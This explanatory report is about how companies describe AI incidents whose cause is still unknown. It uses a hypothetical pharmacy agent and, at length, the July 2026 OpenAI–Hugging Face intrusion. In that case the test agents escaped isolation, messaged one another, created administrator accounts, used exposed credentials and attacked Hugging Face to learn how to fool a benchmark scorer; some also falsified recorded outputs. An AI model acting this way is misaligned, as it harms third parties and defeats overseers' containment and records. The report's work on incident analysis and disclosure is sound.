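# Communicating AI incidents of unknown cause to the public without misleading

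## What is an AI incident of unknown cause, and when does a statement about it mislead?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or nearly causes harm, or acts outside what the people responsible for it allowed. Its cause is unknown when people know that it happened but do not yet know which system caused it, how the system came to act as it did, or which human decisions made it possible. Companies and officials often have to comment when the investigation has barely begun, because customers have noticed the incident and journalists are asking about it.

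The term "AI incident" has no generally accepted definition, as Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Their own definition covers both events that did harm and near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition, set out by Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead "directly or indirectly" to harm. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, use a narrower definition that requires a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The OECD's definition and Dixon and Frase's both require a causal link, so they are hard to apply while the cause is unknown. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts "an alleged harm or near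 harm event" that implicates an AI system, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The word "alleged" lets its editors file an event before anyone has settled its cause. But most listeners will take "AI incident" to mean that AI caused the event, so a company spokesperson who uses the phrase before the cause is known can mislead them.

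Attribution means naming the system, organisation or person behind an event, and it can be made well before the evidence supports it. In October 2026 news reports blamed an AI agent (a program in which a language model decides which software tools to use and acts on the results) for deleting a whole season of a Swedish reality show. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) already treated the claim as disputed. Two days later, Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup, and Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported TV4's denial. TV4 is an interested party, although admitting human error does not flatter it.

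It seems rare for a report to blame the wrong culprit in this way, but common for one to get details wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to check 253 reported incidents against the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources, including the Swedish deletion. The larger gap was that the reports described outcomes but rarely gave the mechanism.

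### Six things that can be unknown

"Cause unknown" usually covers several questions that get answered at different times. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to manage repeat prescriptions, and staff find orders missing one Monday.

| Question | Answer | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Orders vanished from the queue overnight | Monday |
| Which system did it? | The ordering agent, and not an employee using the same account | Tuesday |
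| Is it over? | No: the agent had scheduled a second deletion, which staff now cancel | Thursday |
| How far did it reach? | 2,300 orders in two regions; 90 patients missed doses | Second week |
| Which human decisions allowed it? | A manager had given the agent permission to delete orders | Third week |
| Why did the system do it? | Probably it misread an instruction to clear duplicates | Third month |

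On Monday evening the chain can state only one fact. If it also says the problem is over, it will have to retract that on Thursday. The answer in the last row may never be more certain than "probably", so a company that waits for the full explanation before speaking could wait a very long time.

Something similar happened at a university laboratory. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that installed software without permission and, within twelve minutes, attempted a command reserved for administrators. About eighteen hours later, a second AI agent, assigned to oversight, found one unauthorised package and removed it. Only a forensic review, days after the event, found 107 more unauthorised directories and a corrupted registry. If the laboratory had announced after the first check that it had removed the unauthorised package, the statement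 would have been true but would have misled most readers.

### Why AI causes are hard to find

Calling something the cause of a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so investigators have to reconstruct it from evidence. With AI systems, that evidence tends to be scattered, short-lived and hard to reproduce.

The cause of an AI incident can be hard to establish partly because many organisations share one system. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe a chain of causes that runs from system factors, such as training data and the developer's standing instructions, through contextual factors, such as the task and the tools, to what they call cognitive errors, meaning visible failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly. The developer holds the training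 records, the organisation using the agent knows its settings, and the user may be the only one who knows which accounts the agent could reach. Some evidence belongs to none of them, such as a stranger's web page with a hidden instruction that the agent may have followed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that such a page may have changed or vanished since. Even a developer with every record can remain unsure. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

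Logs help investigators less than outsiders tend to assume. According to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), developers do not foresee which operations will matter to a later investigation, and they switch off full logging to save computing resources or protect privacy. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. Some evidence is never saved. When Gruber and Hilgert examined the personal assistant OpenClaw in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*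 (2026), they found detailed transcripts of its conversations and actions but no lasting copy of the full input the model had received when it made a decision.

Running the system again may not reveal the cause either. Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw identical requests under conditions they kept as constant as they could, and the traces still differed. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a different file. They concluded that even a complete record of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation. If a fault appears in one run out of four, three reruns in a row will miss it about 42 percent of the time.

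Repeated trials with a comparison group can do better. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline in 108 versions, nearly all of them with a matched control that lacked only the condition blamed in the report. For a model *M*, a hazard *H* and a harm *h*, they measured

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

which is the difference in the probability of harm when the experimenters put the hazard in and when they take it out. One rebuild concerned a coding agent from the company Replit, which had deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions in which test and live systems shared a database, and in none of 15 control sessions. Across all the rebuilds, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard, against at most 1 percent without it. Such a result shows that the blamed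 condition can produce the harm. Whether it did so on the day in question still depends on the original records, and the work takes time that a spokesperson does not have on the first afternoon.

An AI model's explanation of its own behaviour is a lead to check against the logs, and a press statement that quotes it as evidence of cause can mislead. In the laboratory incident, the agent said after it was stopped that it had misread the word "continue" as permission. In a later structured debrief, its account fitted the researchers' own hypothesis that a general instruction to be resourceful had outweighed a specific order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga treated both accounts as retrospective self-report and built their timeline from system logs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a model's explanation may reproduce the way people usually explain themselves and have little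 to do with the computation that took place. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models guessed authors' ages, then explained their reasoning after learning the truth; the model that described its bias most fluently was also the most biased.

### What incident records can and cannot settle

Better reporting would remove some of this uncertainty, but Paeth and colleagues argue that some will always remain. They reviewed the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and two classification schemes that analysts had each applied to about 200 incidents, looking for the cases that were hardest to handle under the editing rules. Their study is qualitative and describes work they do themselves. It offers an account of why the gaps persist but gives no figure for how many records lack a known cause.

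The cause of an incident is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It is harder still when logs never captured the relevant inputs or someone has destroyed them. Even a law requiring every company to report would not make these facts available. Analysts also often cannot tell whether an intangible harm, such as discrimination, occurred or only could have. The extent and severity of harm are just as hard to determine. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and some of the children went into foster care. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm can be said to have ended. A recommendation system may affect thousands of people slightly without producing one identifiable victim.

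One of the two schemes labels each technical finding as "known" or "potential" and records the supporting text and the analyst's reasoning beside it. Editors can then upgrade or downgrade the finding as evidence arrives. The study also favours grouping near-identical events as "variants" of one incident, so that a recurring fault does not look like a series of unrelated accidents. The study did not test whether these labels help ordinary readers. Still, a public notice could use the same distinction with little change, for example, by saying that the pharmacy's agent deleted the orders (known), perhaps because it misread an instruction (potential).

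### How a true statement can mislead

A statement misleads when it leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief, even if every sentence in it is true and nobody meant to deceive. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official review found no deliberate distortion, but warnings in the confidential assessments about the limits of the intelligence were missing from the public version or hard to see in it.

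A statement can mislead in four main ways, and the pharmacy could use any of them. The plainest is a false claim, such as "The agent had no permission to delete orders" when a manager had granted it. The second is omission, such as "We have restored every order" with no mention of the 90 patients who missed doses. The third is implicature, which is what a reader infers beyond the literal content. "Some customers in the region lost their orders" is literally true if all of them did, but almost every reader would infer that some did not. The fourth is misplaced emphasis, such as putting "Our engineers restored the queue within 40 minutes" in the headline and the missed doses in the ninth paragraph.

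Every statement leaves something out. An omission can reasonably be called misleading if the missing fact would change what readers believe about the event or do in response. By the same test, a company misleads people if it calls the cause "unknown" after its engineers have narrowed it to two candidates. Van der Bles and colleagues note that some communicators use uncertainty strategically.

They also separate two kinds of uncertainty that public statements tend to blur. Direct uncertainty concerns the fact itself. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the evidence behind the claim. Their illustration is a criminal trial, where Bayes' theorem shows how a piece of forensic evidence should change the odds that the accused is guilty:

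odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence.

The odds on the left express direct uncertainty about guilt. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence points to guilt. It is the chance of finding such evidence if the accused is guilty, divided by the chance of finding it if the accused is innocent, and for a DNA match it may run into the millions. The formula leaves out indirect uncertainty, which is about how far to trust that figure, given the size of the DNA database and the chance of contamination. For the pharmacy, "the agent probably deleted the orders" expresses direct uncertainty, while "We are relying on the supplier's logs, and nobody else has checked them" expresses indirect uncertainty. A reader needs both to judge how firmly to believe the explanation. If the company lists possible explanations, it should also leave room for one that nobody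 has thought of yet.

### Who speaks, and what the wording affects

Several parties may speak about the same event, each with partial knowledge and a stake in the answer. The developer usually knows most about the model, but Ezell and colleagues observe that it has poor incentives to share some of what it finds, since admitting a defect can drive away customers and invite claims. The organisation using the system is better off if the fault lies in the model or with an attacker than in the permissions its own staff granted. A victim wants to get help and warn others, but risks looking careless about security or accusing the wrong party. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced its July 2026 intrusion before anyone had traced it to OpenAI's models. Regulators can earn public confidence by speaking early, but lose it if they name the wrong culprit. They also depend on companies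 coming forward, and Wei and Heim warn that the prospect of fines discourages voluntary reports. The press is rewarded for publishing first, and a correction rarely reaches as many people as the original headline. One company can be in several of these positions at once, as when a developer's model misbehaves in the developer's own tests.

The wording these speakers choose can affect understanding, accountability and later credibility. Understanding is how closely the audience's beliefs match what investigators know, including what they know is uncertain. Accountability is whether the people and organisations whose decisions mattered have to answer for them. Later credibility is whether the audience believes the same speaker next time, particularly after a correction. Wording that improves one can worsen another. For example, a speaker who says "the agent deleted the orders" tells the pharmacy's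 customers accurately what happened, but leaves out the manager who gave the agent permission.

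## What was the public told about the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, and what was later revised?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for the test. The public account changed many times over the next six weeks, partly because investigators learned more. But in August OpenAI also disclosed things that some of its employees had known before its first statement.

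### Hugging Face's notice of 16 July

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came out three days after the company's engineers cut off the intruder. It attributed the whole intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". The engineers had good grounds for this, since they had recovered a log of more than 17,000 actions. The company said twice that it did not know which language model was driving the agent. It was also still working out whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens in the meantime. Philipp Dubach, a blogger who later traced how the public record had changed, thought this was the right level of certainty for a first notice (Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

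Hugging Face's account seems fair in its stated facts, but its guesses were less accurate. The company suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. The model was neither, and the company did not mention the possibility that a leading developer's own test had gone wrong. It also referred to an "attacker" and an "adversary". People in computer security use these words for any intruder, but many other readers must have pictured a criminal or a hostile government directing the agent.

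### How OpenAI made the connection

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from this notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The programmer Simon Willison dates this contact to 16 July in his timeline from a talk that OpenAI gave in August (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*), but OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives 17 July and is the better source.

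At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but they had no reason yet to connect the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

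The two companies made the attribution by comparing their findings, four days after the first public notice. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face's investigators first noticed the server's name, so it is unclear whether they could have made the link sooner.

### OpenAI's statement of 21 July

OpenAI published a statement the next day, under a headline in which the two companies "partner" to address the incident. OpenAI (2026) named its own models, GPT‑5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", as the source. It called its findings preliminary and disclosed that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), the German broadcaster DW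 reported OpenAI as saying that its models "went rogue", a phrase that does not appear in the company's written statement.

By then OpenAI's responders knew more than the statement disclosed. Early on 20 July they had removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on OpenAI's own systems, and disabled 311 software repositories the agents were using to exchange messages. They had also identified the outside account. The statement disclosed that the models had broken through parts of OpenAI's research environment on their way to the internet, but not that agents had been communicating with one another, or that they were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

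Directly after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would take "this" to mean the attack on Hugging Face, which the August report does not support. The alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. According to the company's later account, that activity played no part in the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its systems itself, as OpenAI acknowledged in its next paragraph.

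### Demands for detail and the updates of late July

The statement left a great deal unexplained, and by 24 July AI executives were calling for OpenAI to release more information. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, saying the company was still investigating. A spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date.

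Hugging Face published its own technical account first, a document that ran to 23 pages when a reporter for Fortune (2026) printed it. It very probably appeared on 27 July. The IT firm noze gives that date in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, as do Dubach and the security company Elastic. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, described the account on 28 July as just released, which fits publication the day before.

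The account put the number of recovered actions at about 17,600, where the notice of 16 July had given both "more than 17,000" and "tens of thousands". It also answered the open question about customers. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets and some records of searches, according to the text as it stood on 3 August, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Dubach warns that the five datasets are easy to misread as the extent of the whole intrusion. The agents had also reached an internal database, credentials, several groups of servers and some source code. Even a close reader could come away with too favorable a picture. For example, noze's summary listed the question of customer or partner data as closed, with the answer "no".

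Hugging Face's assurance on 16 July that its software supply chain was "verified clean" could also have misled customers into thinking that the agents had not touched its code. The company specified in brackets that it meant container images and published packages, and nothing published since contradicts that. But the agents had gained write access to source code. According to OpenAI's August report, they modified one private repository on 13 July and proposed a change that never reached a released product.

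Hugging Face then corrected its account more than once, including on how long the intrusion lasted. The recovered campaign ran for about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but the agents spent only "roughly two and a half days" inside Hugging Face, according to text copied by a forum user (skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). On 30 July the company clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had not helped run OpenAI's test, which cleared people readers might have blamed. It also softened a claim about the five datasets. noze's summary, which predates the correction, described them as "holding solutions" to the benchmark, while the corrected text says only that their names and files suggest a connection. Dubach could link to each edit because Hugging Face keeps a public revision history, and he argues that the real failure would have been to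 change a claim silently.

OpenAI added its own update on 28 July above the original statement, which it left unchanged. OpenAI now described the "pre-release model" as "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. On 29 July OpenAI announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour independently.

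### The August disclosures

On 5 August, in a talk at the computer-security conference Black Hat, OpenAI described events going back to May that it had not mentioned in its July statements. Willison's timeline of the talk begins with a training run in which an agent received a task it could not complete without internet access. Within days, agents were leaving messages for one another on a shared server. They first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and by 4 July their activity was so heavy that the server failed.

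On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The independent assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. It covered the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July, but almost all of its data came from 7 July onwards.

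| Subject | Early wording | Later finding | Why the account changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | No number on 16 or 21 July | About 1,200 communicated and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | New evidence for the count; some staff already knew that agents were communicating |
| Motive | To obtain test solutions (21 July) | Mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to Wijk and colleagues | New evidence, with some difference of emphasis from OpenAI |
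| Main model | "Pre-release model" (21 July) | "Internal-only" prototype, never meant for release (28 July) | Clarification |
| Other accounts | None mentioned on 21 July | Four accounts on four services, and a few in other evaluations (28 July) | Staff knew of one on 20 July; the rest appears to be new evidence |
| Duration | "Over a weekend" (16 July) | Four and a half days in all, about two and a half inside Hugging Face; activity inside OpenAI until 19 July | Clarification by Hugging Face; OpenAI's staff knew of the later activity by 20 July |
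| Test environment | "Highly isolated environment" (21 July) | Staff had seen breaches of the isolation in May, June and early July | Staff already held the facts |

### What investigators learned

In July, nobody could have said how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's investigators saw commands arriving through one outside staging point and wrote of "the agent" in the singular. OpenAI had records of the individual runs, but someone still had to find and read them. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They counted only agents that had used this board. They estimate that these agents produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages on it, so the true figures are probably not much higher.

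The first public explanation of the agents' motive was plausible but was later revised. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that "all evidence" suggested the models were fixed on finding a solution for ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face to get test solutions. Hugging Face's account of 27 July also described an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues later found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. They did not submit those answers, because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They went to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

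Many of the agents also had tasks with no legitimate solution to steal, so they could pass only by deceiving the scorer. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn about the scorer, but that some sought solutions to particular tasks and others sought credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver in its own summary, but it also described agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer. The two accounts therefore differ more in emphasis than in substance.

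To determine what the agents were trying to do, the investigators relied on their chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a task. This text is better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, but it can still be misleading. There was far too much of it for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to other agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They reported that these assistants made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents under study had falsified some of the recorded outputs, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

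Even so, the scorer explanation is stronger, because it accounts for why agents that already had the answer kept going. The broader claim of 21 July, that the models were trying to pass a test and were not separately trying to harm Hugging Face, has held up. But "all evidence suggests" was too strong, because OpenAI had connected the two investigations only the day before and hardly anyone could have read much of the evidence.

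### What needed only clearer wording

OpenAI could have described its main model properly without a forensic investigation. "Pre-release" can describe any model that a company has not released, but it normally implies that a release is coming, so a customer could reasonably have concluded that the model behind the attack was about to go on sale. OpenAI's staff presumably knew on 21 July that they had no such plan, and a few more words would have prevented the misunderstanding.

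OpenAI's corrected wording of 28 July was accurate about Hugging Face but could be read too broadly. According to the update, none of the models that OpenAI was preparing to launch had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with this, but adds that a different internal model had taken part in the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next planned model, although OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages and did not intend to release it. Readers would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the 28 July statement that no model in the Astra family had any part in these events.

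OpenAI knew of at least one of the other outside accounts before it spoke publicly, because its responders had found the Hugging Face credentials in one on 20 July. It seems to have found the rest as its review went on. By August the review had reached back to May, when agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face's own platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that episode to the July attack.

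### What some of OpenAI's staff already knew

The first statement and the later record differ most on the test environment. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment". Its August report describes a series of warnings that the isolation was failing.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found instances of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the same server failed on 4 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, removed the credentials that the agents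 had been using and reported the flaw to the vendor. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

These facts do not show that anyone set out to deceive the public. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although on-call responders had recognised it a week earlier. The company has not said whether the people who drafted the 21 July statement knew about the June alert. They were writing one day after the link to Hugging Face emerged. They also had some reason to think the earlier problem was solved, because staff had closed the known flaw and the agents escaped in July through a different one. The statement also admitted that the isolation had failed.

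The statement did not indicate, however, that the isolation had failed before. Knowing this would have changed what many readers believed. A single failure in a well-isolated environment suggests that the models were unexpectedly capable. If staff had already seen agents break the isolation and had let the tests continue, their decisions look much more important. By the test set out earlier, the statement misled people about how much warning OpenAI had received, whether or not its writers knew about the earlier failures.

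OpenAI judged the warnings differently in its two publications of 26 August. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". The report's wording means only that a faster response was possible, whereas in the summary OpenAI concedes that it fell short. Journalists would have given noticeably different impressions depending on which document they quoted.

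Almost everything known about these warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident, and they did not see its report before publication. The admissions are embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe, but no outsider has checked whether the list is complete.

### What remained undisclosed at the end of August

OpenAI's report does not include the prompt the agents received. According to a summary by Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to use one specified vulnerability and would fail if it used any other approach. This counts against the idea that OpenAI had asked for an attack on an outside company. The exact text would still let outsiders judge how clearly the instructions set limits and how hard they pushed the agents to keep trying.

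The main model has no public name, and OpenAI removed from the independent report some details of how it had trained and used the model. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so some passages appear only in paraphrase. It also withheld the name of the outside company whose customer's account the agents used for storage. Other gaps may be due more to ignorance than to secrecy. For example, Wijk and colleagues could not find out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

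OpenAI has also not explained the advice of 27 June. Its report omits why the on-call staff thought the run could continue and whom they told. At the end of August, the company was still reviewing how its employees had responded to the early signals.

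## Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

In experiments where a scientist or a public agency reports a figure, admitting uncertainty usually reduces readers' trust in the speaker very little. Readers trust the figure itself somewhat less, especially if the speaker calls it uncertain without saying how uncertain. It is much less clear whether these findings also hold for a company that does not know why its own AI system caused harm.

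Many people who inform the public for a living expect bad results from admitting uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, mention doctors who fear confusing their patients, journalists who leave uncertainty out, and one group of researchers who argued that more openness about it "does more harm than good". Hugging Face took that risk in July 2026, when it said twice that it did not know which model was driving the intruder.

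### Ranges and verbal statements

Van der Bles and her colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and then in a field experiment on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing one figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom or the number of tigers left in India. Some saw only the figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and how trustworthy they thought its source was, on scales from 1 to 7.

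The range had no detectable effect on trust in the number or in its source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51, but trust in the source fell only from 4.55 to 4.19.

To compare such results across experiments, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation.

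Across the four online experiments combined, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by d = 0.55 and trust in the source by d = 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by d = 0.15, and its effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of d = 0.21 means that a random reader of the plain figure trusts the source more than a random reader of the verbal statement about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the statement had no effect.

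Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range damages trust less than a verbal statement of uncertainty because its precision makes the speaker look less incompetent. Another possible explanation is that readers take less doubt from a range. In the first experiment, people found the figure a little more uncertain when they saw the range and far more uncertain when they read the verbal statement. In the fourth, the more uncertain people found the number, the less they trusted it. The second experiment, with 877 people, also fits this explanation, because doubling or halving the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the figure was. They seem to have noticed that there was a margin without taking in its size. A speaker who gives a range should therefore also say whether it is wide.

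Hedging words have even less effect. When the researchers put "estimated" or "around" before a number, trust did not fall, but readers did not find the number any more uncertain. A pharmacy that writes "an estimated 90 patients missed doses" will probably keep its customers' trust in the figure, but most will not realise that the true number could be 60 or 150.

In the field experiment, on 15 October 2019, readers of a live BBC article about unemployment were randomly shown that the rate had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 participants, those who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the other readers did. This is good evidence that giving a range in ordinary news does not reduce trust. The experiment did not test open verbal admissions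 of uncertainty, because the only verbal version used the word "estimated". The participants had also chosen to click on a survey link, about three quarters of them were men, and they already thought highly of the statisticians.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the figures mattered a great deal to readers. The 10,519 participants read that about 17 percent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10 to 34 percent, and others a verbal statement like the one in the earlier experiments. A further study asked 2,309 people in the United Kingdom about daily deaths, either in the past week or in a forecast for the next one. The table shows how much ratings on the seven-point scales differed from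 those of people who saw the figure alone.

| Experiment | Number, with range | Number, with verbal statement | Source, with range | Source, with verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | −0.21 (could be chance) | −1.01 | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.12 |
| Kerr and colleagues, United Kingdom | +0.11 (could be chance) | −0.36 | No significant change | No significant change |

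The results followed the same pattern, though the verbal statement reduced trust less than in the first experiment. Readers trusted the forecast no less than the estimate for the past week. But in the British study, people who saw a range considered the figure no more uncertain than people who saw none, so the range may have left trust intact partly because it conveyed little about the uncertainty.

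Some evidence suggests that admitting uncertainty can reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier COVID-19 experiment in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Admitting uncertainty also did not significantly increase trust in the speaker in any of their own comparisons or in those of van der Bles and her colleagues. These two sets of experiments therefore don't support recommending candour as a way to win trust.

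### Disagreement among experts

"Uncertain" can mean that a measurement has a margin of error, that nobody has studied the question yet, that later research may change the answer, or that experts disagree. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) used these meanings to sort 48 publications, which covered 68 experiments and almost 39,000 participants.

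Disagreement did the most damage. Seventeen of the publications reported that it lowered people's beliefs, certainty, trust or intentions, and none reported an overall gain. Gustafson and Rice offer several explanations, including that people may dislike conflict more than vagueness. Disagreement is also the only one of these messages that gives readers direct evidence against the claim, because they learn that someone qualified rejects it.

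Some of this damage is accurate understanding, though. In many of the 17 publications, people lowered their estimate of how sure scientists were, as they should if scientists really do disagree. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and found that disagreement slightly lowered support for the claim (d = 0.12) but had no significant effect on credibility.

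After an AI incident, the practical danger is that a company will make an unfinished investigation sound like a dispute. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers have two possible explanations for the deleted orders and have read half the logs. Saying "Experts are divided on the cause" would misdescribe the situation and probably reduce trust. If experts do disagree, leaving that out would mislead people, even if it preserved trust. Gustafson and Rice also excluded experiments that presented the conflict in separate messages, so their review does not cover cases where two companies publish contradictory accounts.

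Disclosing known gaps in knowledge, the type of uncertainty closest to an unknown cause, had mixed effects. Six publications reported some positive effect and seven some negative one. Jensen (2008) found that readers trusted scientists more when news reports included the limitations of their research. In an experiment on earthquake risk, people trusted the scientists more when the estimate came with an explanation of its limits. But other experiments found that mentioning gaps lowered belief or credibility. Guo and colleagues found a small average gain in credibility (d = 0.09) for a broader category that includes such gaps. Gustafson and Rice count "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a gap in knowledge, while Guo and colleagues treat that kind of wording as a technical margin of error. This may partly explain why the two reviews disagree about how harmless technical uncertainty is.

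Gustafson and Rice conclude that ranges and probabilities never had negative effects, but their table includes an exception. In experiments on chemical hazards by Johnson and Slovic (1995), ranges made people trust the source more but rate its expertise lower. A follow-up, described in a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, had less favourable results. Equal numbers of participants agreed and disagreed that the government was being honest when it discussed a range, and about a third thought it seemed less competent. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, such results make sense if trust has separate parts, so that admitting uncertainty can make a speaker seem more honest and less competent at the same time. A single question about "trust" can miss both changes if they cancel out.

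### What the averages hide

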